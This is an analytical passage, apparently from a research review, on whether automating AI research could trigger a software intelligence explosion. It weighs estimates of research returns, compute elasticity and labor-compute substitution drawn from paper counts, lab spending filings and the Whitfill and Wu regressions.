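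The separate values of λ and β are even less certain than their ratio. For vision, the median λ is 1.41, but its 90% range runs from 0.29 to 6.02. The median λ is above 1 in all four fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, though they hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate. The speed of an explosion depends on the gap between λ and β, so even an accurate ratio would not be enough to determine it.

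### Paper counts for language models

None of these fields is language modeling, which matters most for current AI. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models, as well as to vision and reinforcement learning, again using OpenAlex. For language models, they selected papers listed under both natural language processing and deep learning.

Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three fields, according to Chan and colleagues, who base their own case for a possible explosion partly on these numbers. Language models have the highest central estimate, and their 90% interval lies above 1. But the three intervals are wide and overlap, so the estimates don't reliably rank the fields.

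Ho and Whitfill describe their input as the number of papers and say that previous work did the same, but the 2024 study counted distinct authors. The two counts need different corrections. They may also grow at different rates, because authors can each write more papers or work in larger teams.

### People or total effort

A count of authors measures only labor, so a return estimated from it still needs the full correction for growth in compute. Erdil and colleagues list growth in experimental compute among the things their input measure could miss.

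Ho and Whitfill, by contrast, treat the number of papers as a measure of total research effort. Their r is therefore a combined return, which they multiply by 1−ε to find the labor return. Based on how OpenAI divides its spending, they put ε at about two thirds, which cuts every estimate to about a third of its original value. The range falls from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and none of the three fields reaches the threshold.

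The conclusion is less dramatic if ε is lower. With a combined return of 1.9, the labor return stays above 1 as long as ε is below about 0.47. With a combined return of 1.2, ε would have to be below about 0.17.

A paper stands for a fixed amount of effort if each paper takes about as much thought and computation as papers did before. In deep learning, the computation behind a typical paper has probably grown a great deal, but a paper adds 1 to the count whether it used one chip or a thousand. If computation per paper has grown, total effort grew faster than the number of papers, and multiplying by 1−ε is too small a correction. In the extreme case, where thought per paper stays constant and compute per paper keeps rising, counting papers is equivalent to counting people.

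If spending on experiments per author stayed constant in each field, and the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, experiment compute would grow 0.35 a year faster than the number of authors, in natural log terms. The next table applies both readings to the four fields in the 2024 study, with ε at 0.5, to show how much the choice between them matters.

| Field | r by division | Labor return if the count tracks total effort | Labor return if the count tracks people | ε at which the return on people falls to 1 |
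|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The choice matters most for the older and slower-growing fields. The number of SAT authors grew only 9% a year, while a dollar bought about 41% more compute each year. Under these assumptions, labor supplied about a sixth of the growth in research effort, so a return of 4.17 falls to 0.7. In vision, the number of authors grew faster, so labor supplied about 40% of the growth in effort and the correction is smaller.

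An ε of 0.5 may be too high for SAT solvers and linear programming, if researchers in those fields can test ideas on an ordinary computer. For vision, the assumption of constant spending per author probably understates spending, because budgets for deep learning experiments rose. The table is an illustration, but with ε at 0.5, growth of 33% a year in experiment compute would be enough to bring the vision estimate below 1. The number of authors grew much faster than that.

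### Spillovers and the quality of researchers

Other errors in the counts could raise the estimate of r instead. Ideas move between fields, so many people who improve language models never published on language. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and Ho and Whitfill note that work in computer vision heavily inspired this feature. A count of language papers leaves out that work. Adding all vision papers would not solve the problem, because most have nothing to do with language models.

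The boundary matters because narrow fields tend to grow faster than broad ones. Erdil and colleagues point out that a new specialty starts from a low base, so its membership can multiply while the wider discipline grows slowly. If the relevant input for vision were a broader group that grew half as fast, the same progress would give an r of 2.9 instead of 1.45. Ho and Whitfill think that counting academic research alongside the work of AI companies would probably raise the estimated returns for the same reason. (They also made an estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute, which leaves out academia altogether.)

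How far to broaden the count is a matter of judgment. Ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful than their number implies, since it's often unclear whether they work at the scale of the largest models. Erdil and colleagues found that testing which measure of input best predicts progress mostly doesn't settle the question, because often no measure predicts progress better than assuming that input has no effect.

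Spillovers complicate forecasts as well as estimates. If a lab's past progress depended on thousands of outside researchers, its AI workforce would have to replace their contribution too, or the lab would have to keep relying on a community that might grow much more slowly. A higher r estimated from a broader count of researchers applies to a doubling of the whole community, not just of one lab's workforce.

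Counting researchers also treats them all as equally productive. When a field expands quickly, new researchers may be less productive than existing ones, so effective labor may grow more slowly than headcount. If the average quality of vision researchers had fallen 10% a year, effective labor would have grown at 0.53 a year instead of 0.64, and the uncorrected return would be 1.74. Ho and Whitfill see counting papers as a partial remedy, since more productive researchers publish more. That works only if the number of papers tracks the number of useful ideas, but a field's publishing habits can change for other reasons.

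These adjustments raise r and the correction for compute lowers it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Counting researchers more broadly changes the measured growth of labor, while the correction depends on ε and the growth of compute. If the wider community of researchers also used more and more compute, its labor return would still be lower than the uncorrected estimate.

### Training efficiency and running efficiency

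Even with perfect counts, these estimates would not measure the compute needed to run a model, which is what the feedback loop depends on. The vision estimate uses the compute needed to train a model. The reinforcement learning estimate uses sample efficiency, the amount of experience a system needs to learn a task, which isn't a measure of compute. A method that learns from half as many attempts could still take more computation per attempt.

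For this reason, Epoch AI cautions that an r of 1 doesn't always mark a real threshold in these fields. According to Ho and Whitfill, the model of the feedback loop holds exactly if software means running efficiency. If it means training efficiency, a lab could use the improvement to train a smarter model instead. The feedback model then applies only if doubling effective training compute, which makes the AI researchers smarter, helps exactly as much as doubling their number, and nobody has shown that it does.

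Chess is a closer match here, because Stockfish's efficiency is the computing time it needs to play at a given level. SAT solvers and linear programming are also closer, but only in this respect, and all three fields study different problems from those in AI research. Computer vision, the field with the best data on training, is a poor match for the quantity that drives the loop.

Tadepalli tries to avoid both the field-wide counts and the mismatch by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in staff at AI labs. Efficiency here means the research output a lab gets from each unit of compute that runs its AI systems. The estimated return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Much of that width comes from uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

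Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model, so the 1.07 return is also uncorrected. If experiment compute grew only as fast as staff, correcting for it would bring the labor return below 1 for any ε above about 0.07.

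## Growth accounting with a lab's staff and compute

Ho and Whitfill's second method measures staff and compute separately at OpenAI, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 2025, and weights each by an estimate of its importance. Economists call this technique growth accounting. Unlike counts of papers and authors, it can separate the contribution of staff from that of compute.

### From 1.29 to 0.32

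Over those years, OpenAI's spending on compute grew by about 1.3 a year in log terms (gK) and its staff by about 0.85 (gL). Ho and Whitfill use 1.1 for software growth (gA), which means the compute needed to train a language model to a given level fell by about two thirds each year. They put the compute elasticity ε at about 0.67.

Compute added about 0.87 a year to the growth of research effort (two thirds of 1.3), and staff added 0.28 (one third of 0.85). Effort therefore grew at 1.15 a year, and dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a combined return of 0.96, slightly below the threshold of 1. With experiment compute fixed, the return to labor is a third of the combined return, or 0.32. Ignoring compute would mean dividing 1.1 by 0.85, which gives an uncorrected return of 1.29, well above the threshold.

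If λ is 1 and a fully automated lab completes its first doubling of software in a month, then with a return of 1.29 it completes ten doublings in under six months. With the corrected figures, each doubling takes 64% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 18 years.

| Compute elasticity (ε) | Growth of research effort | Combined return | Labor return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (compute ignored) | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
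| 0.16 | 0.92 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

After the threefold cut, this estimate is below 1, as are the ones Ho and Whitfill made from counts of papers. The reduction is fourfold relative to the uncorrected 1.29, because OpenAI's compute grew faster than its staff.

The break-even formula shows how wrong the inputs would have to be. The labor return reaches 1 when ε is (1.1 − 0.85) / (1.1 − 0.85 + 1.3), or about 0.16. Alternatively, with ε at 0.67, software would have to grow as fast as effort divided by labor's exponent. That is 1.15/0.33, or about 3.5 a year, which means improving more than 30-fold annually. (The fastest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold, which would give a labor return of 0.67.)

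The growth rates are also flawed. The figure for gK measures dollars, and a dollar buys more computation each year. If prices fell by 30% a year, the quantity of compute grew at a rate of about 1.65, and the labor return would be 0.27. Total compute spending also includes serving customers, so compute for experiments may have grown faster or slower than the total. The staff figure includes people who do no research, but this hardly matters after correcting for falling compute prices. Even if OpenAI's research labor had not grown at all, the labor return would be only 0.42, because compute alone raised effort by 0.87 a year.

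### Why a share of spending can stand for ε

Nobody has measured ε at OpenAI directly. Ho and Whitfill inferred it from the company's 2024 budget. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share of the total for the two was 59%. The share rose to about 75% when they counted only research staff, added pay in equity and included a broader range of research spending. They used the midpoint, 0.67, as their estimate of ε.

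A share of spending might equal an elasticity because a lab would move money between compute and researchers until an extra dollar achieved the same on either. If a lab spends $200 million on compute for experiments and $100 million on researchers, one percent more compute costs $2 million and one percent more labor costs $1 million. Since an extra dollar achieves the same on either, the extra compute adds twice as much to research effort as the extra labor. Compute's elasticity, ε, is therefore twice labor's, and since the two sum to 1, ε is two thirds, the same as compute's share of the budget.

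Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result for any number of inputs. They can assume the elasticities sum to 1 because research effort has no natural units, and λ captures any further effect of doing research on a larger scale.

The argument requires that the lab can buy as much of each input as it wants without changing its price, and that it chooses the cheapest mix. The lab's power over the prices it charges customers doesn't affect the calculation, which uses shares of cost rather than revenue, but its power over what it pays suppliers and employees does. Suppose OpenAI can attract another researcher only by raising pay for everyone, so that each new hire costs 50% more than that person's own salary. OpenAI will then stop hiring while an extra researcher is still worth more than the salary. Labor's share of spending therefore understates its importance, and in the example above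 ε would be 0.57 instead of 0.67. With OpenAI's growth rates, the labor return would be 0.43.

Scarce chips bias the estimate the other way, but only if labs cannot get all the chips they would buy at the going price. If scarcity only raises the price, labs can still choose the cheapest mix of chips and staff, and the spending shares remain valid. Rationing of chips seems plausible, since Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. If an extra dollar of compute would have added twice as much to research as an extra dollar of labor, a compute spending share of two thirds implies an ε of 0.8 and a labor return of 0.18. But Axios also notes that some of the investment pays for future capacity, such as data center leases. Counting that money as current research compute would make ε look too high.

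High pay is harder to interpret. If labs bid up salaries because a few researchers contribute an enormous amount, the pay reflects the value of their work, and labor's larger share correctly lowers ε. But a lab may also pay people to keep them from joining a competitor, or grant shares that later become worth far more than expected. In those cases, recorded pay exceeds what the lab thought the research was worth, so labor's share is too high and ε is too low.

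The choice of what to count as research spending may matter just as much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute outside final training runs. With $700 million in salaries, compute's share would be 87% and the labor return only 0.12. Including equity would bring compute's share back down, but 0.67 does not seem extreme by comparison.

Labs may also misjudge what they need. Cunningham and colleagues argue that spending would still be informative, because it reflects what a lab believes each input contributes. For ε to be as low as 0.16 when compute takes two thirds of the budget, an extra dollar spent on researchers would have to raise research effort about ten times as much as an extra dollar spent on compute. Labs might leave a gap that large if they cannot find good people at any price, but otherwise they would have been wasting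 most of their research budgets.

### One lab, three years

The calculation compares inputs at one company with software progress across the industry. As Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on, whose staff and compute probably grew more slowly. Including that research would raise the labor return, but the adjustment would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If the relevant labor and compute both grew half as fast as OpenAI's, the labor return would be 0.64. It would reach 1 only if both grew less than a third as fast.

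The calculation also assumes that software improved at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this weak and note that progress might have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In the Jones law, progress accelerates when effort grows faster than steady progress requires, and dividing the growth rate of software by that of effort then gives too low a return. For example, if β is 1 and the growth rate of software was itself rising by 10% a year, the combined return would be 1.04 instead of 0.96. The labor return would still be only 0.35.

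Ho and Whitfill's warning about stretching the Jones model far beyond its data applies here too. The estimate of 0.32 comes from a period when OpenAI's compute grew faster than its staff, and at these growth rates compute per employee rose roughly fourfold in three years. Applying the estimate to full automation on fixed hardware is therefore an extrapolation, because each researcher, human or AI, would then have far less compute for experiments.

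### How labs divide their compute

The best public figures on how labs use research compute come from stock market filings. In January 2026, two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of training the models that each company released, allowing one quarter between the spending and the release, and compared the results with the earlier estimate for OpenAI.

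| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final training runs made up less than half of spending at all three companies, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented research models. The figure for MiniMax is uncertain because its video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost and could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

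Not all of the remaining money went to experiments. Denain and Wu also point out that their figures measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle while researchers look for bugs. Research outside final runs therefore probably took a smaller share of computation than of spending.

Adding the cost of serving customers requires data on a company's whole budget. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion included staff, whose cost Epoch AI could not separate out. Anthropic's prospectus later showed higher costs. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*, reports $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure,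 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Adding the loss to revenue and subtracting compute and infrastructure leaves more than $5 billion in other costs.

These figures give a rough lower bound on compute's share of research spending. If we subtract a plausible amount for final training runs from the $4.1 billion and count all of Anthropic's other costs as research labor, which certainly overstates labor's share, compute's share is still nearly 40%. With an ε of 0.4 and OpenAI's growth rates, the labor return is 0.64.

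Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth in compute spending at about fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. These figures don't separate compute for experiments from compute for serving customers. Customers probably use a great deal of Anthropic's compute now, since its revenue was $16 billion in the first half of 2026.

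Data on staff are just as coarse. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which is 0.7 to 1.1 in log terms. Tadepalli uses 0.86, based on figures of 0.85 for OpenAI and 0.88 for AI labs more broadly. These counts include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

Updating the calculation with these figures changes little. If staff grew at 0.86, software grew at 1.1 and ε is two thirds, the labor return is 0.36 with OpenAI's recent growth in compute spending and 0.30 with Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software, staff and experiment compute all tripled each year. In that case research effort also tripled, whatever the spending shares, so the combined return is 1. If ε is two thirds, the labor return is then 0.33.

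### The AI labor that headcounts miss

Growth in staff was a reasonable measure of growth in research labor while people did nearly all the thinking. That stopped being true at Anthropic during 2025 and 2026, when AI came to write most of the company's code and complete about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

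Anthropic's staff divided the company's model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that the company published only totals, so outsiders cannot check which tasks have been automated.

OpenAI's data show a similar change in spending. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000 a year, which is enough to hire another person in many industries but would not appear in a headcount.

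If AI adds labor that headcounts miss, true gL is higher than measured gL, and the estimate of r is too high. Ho and Whitfill's estimate mostly avoids this error because AI did little of the work in the years they studied, but anyone who repeats the calculation with 2026 staff data will overestimate r.

The share of code and the share of supervised work don't measure how much labor AI adds. Programming is only part of research, and staff may ask AI for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collect more direct estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the second figure is very likely too high. The next table shows how each gain would change the estimates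 if it had occurred within a single year. It assumes that staff grew at 0.85, compute at 1.3 and software at 1.1, with ε at two thirds.

| Gain in output per employee over the year | True growth of labor | Software growth divided by labor growth | Labor return after correcting for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.32 |
| 1.4 times | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
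| 4 times | 2.24 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

A gain of 1.4 times is enough to bring the uncorrected return below 1. The corrected return changes much less, because compute already accounts for most of the growth in effort in that calculation.

The table holds software growth at 1.1, but more AI labor should also make software improve faster after a delay. During that delay, dividing software growth by the growth of effort makes the return look too low. Leaving out AI labor makes it look too high, so a calculation for 2026 would combine two errors in opposite directions. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the steady-growth formula to hold if AI starts to accelerate research, and they list measuring returns under those conditions as future work.

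AI labor also distorts estimates of ε, because labs pay for it through the compute bill. Suppose a lab spends 60% of its research budget on experiments, 30% on staff and 10% on running AI researchers. Someone who saw only the compute total would estimate ε at 0.7 instead of the correct 0.6. The error was probably small in 2024 but may not be now. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend on running AI systems for research.

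### What companies could report

The companies have the figures needed to fix these problems. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report their research spending, split among people, experiments and AI researchers, to governments and independent auditors in a standard format. They argue that existing reporting laws either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or do not specify what companies should measure. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but each chooses which figures to publish.

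The three-way split would separate AI labor from experiments, and several years of data would show how fast each part of the budget was growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask for more detail, including the number of researchers and of engineers at each level of seniority, and spending on each kind of compute by area of research. They also want the training compute of models released since 2024, because estimates of software growth depend on it. METR notes that in the first half of 2026 labs released a lot of useful data on AI's contribution to research, but that they could release much more.

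Spending has to be converted into quantities before it can go into the formula. If a lab's research budget triples while the average price of its inputs falls by a fifth, its research input grows 3.75-fold. No standard price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest that labs build and publish their own.

Even complete accounts would show spending shares, not elasticities. As a quick check, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Suppose a manager expects progress to be 20% faster with twice the researchers and 44% faster with twice the compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, those answers imply an ε of two thirds, and doubling both should make progress 73% faster. If the manager expects a gain larger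 than 73%, labor and compute are probably complements.

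## What labs' spending shows about replacing compute with labor

Spending shares give at best a value of ε for the period when the lab spent the money. They don't show how ε would change if a lab suddenly had a thousand times as much research labor and the same number of chips. That change depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. How labs have responded to cheaper compute is some evidence about σ.

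The Cobb-Douglas correction assumes a σ of 1. If σ is higher, ε falls as labor becomes abundant, so the correction lowers the labor return too much. If σ is lower, ε rises and the correction lowers it too little. OpenAI's figures give a labor return of 0.32. With a σ of 2.58, a tenfold increase in labor would raise that return to about 0.65, and a thousandfold increase would raise it to 0.93. With a σ of 0.5, a tenfold increase would cut it to 0.05.

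### How prices reveal σ

The price of compute has fallen steeply relative to the pay of AI researchers. A lab that minimizes its research costs should respond by using more compute per researcher, and how much more it uses shows how easily compute and researchers can replace each other.

If w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute, the general formula for research effort implies that the cheapest mix is

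K / L = c × (w/p)^σ

where c is a constant. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises by σ percent. When σ is 1, the extra quantity exactly offsets the lower price, so compute's share of spending stays the same. The table shows what a cost-minimizing lab would do if compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages.

| σ | Compute per employee | Spending on compute relative to spending on staff |
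|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls to a tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | falls to about a third |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 2.58 | about 380 times as much | 38 times as much |

### Four labs and two answers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu applied this method to AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. They regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of w/p, so the slope is an estimate of σ. They gave each lab its own constant to remove lasting differences between labs.

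The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute per employee rose much faster than the relative price of compute fell, which suggests that compute and labor are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, because a researcher may need bigger experiments as the largest models grow. In this model, the input that matters is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

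E = x × K / T

Here E is the number of experiments (not total research effort), T is training compute, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest run is informative enough, x is 1,000.

With this definition, the price trend reverses. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run becomes a thousand times bigger, an experiment of frontier size costs a hundred times as much. Labs responded to these rising costs by devoting a larger share of spending to experiments, as one would expect if they could not easily replace experiments with labor. Adding the logarithm of training compute to the regression, with no other changes, lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero,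 the value at which experiments and labor are perfect complements.

The next table shows how both estimates changed when Whitfill and Wu varied the data or the method. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
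| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That's true of the second column, but the first includes an estimate of 0.89, which is below 1 rather than above it and fits Cobb-Douglas well. The estimate using data from 2020 onwards is also consistent with a σ of 1. So the case for strong substitution depends on how one prices compute and on data from before 2020.

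### What each answer would mean

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an explosion when AI has replaced human researchers and hardware is fixed. In terms of the Jones law, the conditions are:

| σ | Condition for an explosion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | The combined return is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−ε) × λ > β | The labor return is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Improvements get easier to find |

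When σ is above 1, enough labor can eventually make up for a fixed stock of compute, so forecasters can use the combined return without reducing it. When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, and software growth can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition implausible because it would mean that even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion.

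Even strong substitution would not guarantee one. OpenAI's combined return of 0.96 is slightly below the threshold of 1, although the gap is well within the uncertainty in the data. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from papers on language models gives a combined return of 1.9. With that return, if ε starts at two thirds, the labor return starts at 0.63, and with a σ of 2.58 the labor return would pass 1 before labor had grown fourfold.

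The value of σ also affects how much past progress we should credit to labor. If σ is 2.58, compute's share of research spending must have risen steeply as compute got cheaper. Suppose compute takes two thirds of spending now and used to be ten times more expensive relative to wages. Its share and ε would then both have been only about 5%. Researchers would deserve nearly all the credit for progress in those early years, and applying today's ε to computer vision in 2012 would greatly understate their contribution.

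If experiments and labor are perfect complements, research effort grows only as fast as the scarcer of the two. Extra researchers therefore account for all of the growth in effort while researchers are the scarcer input, and none of it while experiments are.

### A number of experiments that never changes

The second result has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, only a news report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute. So they assumed research compute was one third of training compute for every lab in every year. If K/T is always one third and x is constant, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. They warn in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

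The assumption also changes what the regression measures. It makes research compute equal to training compute divided by three, and training compute is also a control variable. Controlling for it leaves only the number of employees to explain. So the estimate near zero means that staff numbers hardly responded to the relative price of compute, given the size of a lab's training runs. That may be true for many reasons unrelated to experiments, such as a lab hiring mainly when it raised money from investors.

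If researchers and compute were perfect complements and the number of experiments stayed constant, a lab would also have no reason to hire more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's own estimate that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. The strict version of the model cannot explain this hiring, although some of the new employees worked on products and some researchers may have found ways to learn from smaller experiments, which would raise x.

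It has an equally odd implication for past progress. If experiments were the scarce input and their number never grew, research effort never grew either. In the Jones law, software can grow steadily on constant effort only if β is zero, meaning that improvements did not get harder to find. Forethought makes a related argument. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If these experiments had been a bottleneck, progress should have slowed, but it did not. In the model, steady progress on falling effort requires a negative β, which is Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion. More likely, researchers did not need near-frontier experiments, or needed fewer of them as they got better at extrapolating.

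A better measure of research compute would change the estimates of σ if its trend differed from that of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only a tenth of its research and development compute on final training runs, which implies that other research used about nine times as much compute as those runs. That ratio is far from one third, although the two figures may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the slope in either model, because the constant term absorbs it. But if the true ratio of research to training compute rose 1% each time the relative price of compute fell 1%, the σ of 2.58 should be 3.58. If the ratio fell at that rate, σ should be 1.58. A rising ratio could similarly move the second estimate from about zero to about 1.

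When they first published the analysis online, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the second model if they had to, and that compute could be a major bottleneck. They reasoned that if the first model were right, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This test is weak because they calculate research compute from training compute, so any error in the training figures affects both the outcome and the control. The regression then gives too much weight to training compute and too little to prices, even if the first model is right. Whitfill and Wu also acknowledged that adding a control can increase the bias if both models are wrong. In the later paper, they say only that it isn't obvious which model is correct.

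### Guesses about pay and chips

Both models also depend on rough data on wages, staff and compute prices. Whitfill and Wu calculated average pay from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other labs and years, they estimated the salary of a mid-level researcher from job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assumed salary makes up 40% of total pay. The staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees. For compute prices, they matched each lab to its cloud provider and guessed which chips it used each year.

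They simulated these data errors, which widened the standard errors to 0.66 for the first model and 0.42 for the second. The main estimates still fall on opposite sides of 1, so choosing the right model matters more than cleaning up the data. But the simulations treat the errors as random noise. If recorded pay increasingly understated the cost of hiring, for example because fast-growing labs struggled to train and manage new staff, then the true relative price of labor rose faster than the recorded price, and the first model's estimate of σ is too high.

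Simultaneity is also a problem. A breakthrough might make researchers more valuable, which raises their pay, and also let each of them make good use of more chips. Pay and compute per employee would then rise together without either causing the other. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this by using only the part of pay that follows general wages for skilled workers in each lab's area. The results barely changed, although local wages predict the price ratio only weakly in the second model. With just four labs, the usual standard errors are also unreliable.

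Perhaps the biggest problem for forecasting is that full automation on fixed hardware would reverse the past trend. As compute got cheaper, labs used much more of it per employee, whereas automation would add enormous amounts of labor to the same chips. The formula assumes that σ is the same in both directions and at any ratio of labor to compute, but a lab that found it easy to use more compute per researcher might still find it hard to use more researchers per chip.

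### Davidson's objection and Whitfill's reply

In an online discussion of the results, Tom Davidson objected to the condition for complements, which assumes that better software supplies more AI researchers but no more experiments. If better software multiplies both, research effort grows in proportion to software whatever the value of σ, and an explosion requires only that λ is larger than β. If λ is 1, β must be below 1, whereas Whitfill and Wu's condition required β to be below zero.

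Whitfill agreed that this works if raw compute is the input, but not if experiments must keep up with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu also note in the paper that better software multiplies research compute (K) and training compute (T) by the same factor (A). A therefore cancels in the number of near-frontier experiments, x × (A × K) / (A × T).

Whitfill added that a lab might avoid the cancellation by choosing not to train larger models, but said he needed to think about this more. Davidson agreed that a lab could hold the capability of its models fixed, at least for a while, and use better software to train them with less and less compute. Experiments at that level would also need less compute, and the lab could build up a vast workforce of equally capable AI researchers before it returned to training larger models.

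The strategy works only if the frozen models can already do all of the research. Otherwise, humans must still do the remaining tasks, and Tadepalli shows that efficiency gains alone then stop producing acceleration, because those tasks hold back everything else. Methods that labs develop at a fixed level might also work less well when the labs return to larger models.

Another participant doubted that software would reduce the compute needed for experiments and for AI researchers at the same rate, since experiments mostly use compute to train models, while AI researchers mostly use it for inference. Whitfill worked out what happens if the two kinds of efficiency improve separately. If experiments and AI researchers are complements, the slower improvement limits progress, so the returns to research have to be high enough in both. For example, if software cut the compute needed per AI researcher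 to a tenth but the compute per experiment only to a third, research effort could rise only about threefold under near-perfect complementarity. If they are substitutes, high enough returns in either would be enough.

Davidson's objection makes σ less important, but it doesn't by itself make an explosion likely. As in the Cobb-Douglas version, a forecaster who assumes that future experiments will need less compute must also count past reductions. At OpenAI's growth rates and an ε of two thirds, past research effort then grew at about 1.9 a year, and λ/β is 0.58. Compute would no longer impose a ceiling, but progress would still slow down. The objection supports the case for an explosion only if software grew much faster than research inputs, or if ε is much lower than the spending data suggest.

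It also changes the first estimate of σ. If better software makes each chip do more research, the effective price of compute fell faster than the rental price. If the rental price fell 30% a year relative to wages and software efficiency doubled every eight months, adjusting for software would add 1.04 to the annual log growth rates of both compute per employee and the relative price of labor. The estimate of σ would then fall from 2.58 to about 1.4. Because the adjustment adds the same amount to both growth rates, it always moves the estimate towards 1 and never past it.

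### Evidence from outside the four labs

Before Whitfill and Wu, people who worried about compute bottlenecks took their estimates of σ from other industries. Forethought discusses a 2014 estimate of about 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit any speedup of AI software progress to about sixfold if the two inputs have equal weight. Davidson argues in that discussion that even a tenfold limit is implausibly low, because an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could do so much to design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Long-run estimates of σ for the economy also tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around whichever input has become abundant. Davidson's preferred range implies a σ between 0.83 and 1. These are reasonable arguments against relying on the manufacturing figure, but they rest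 on judgment about how AI research works, and most of the economic studies covered only about a twofold change in the ratio of labor to capital.

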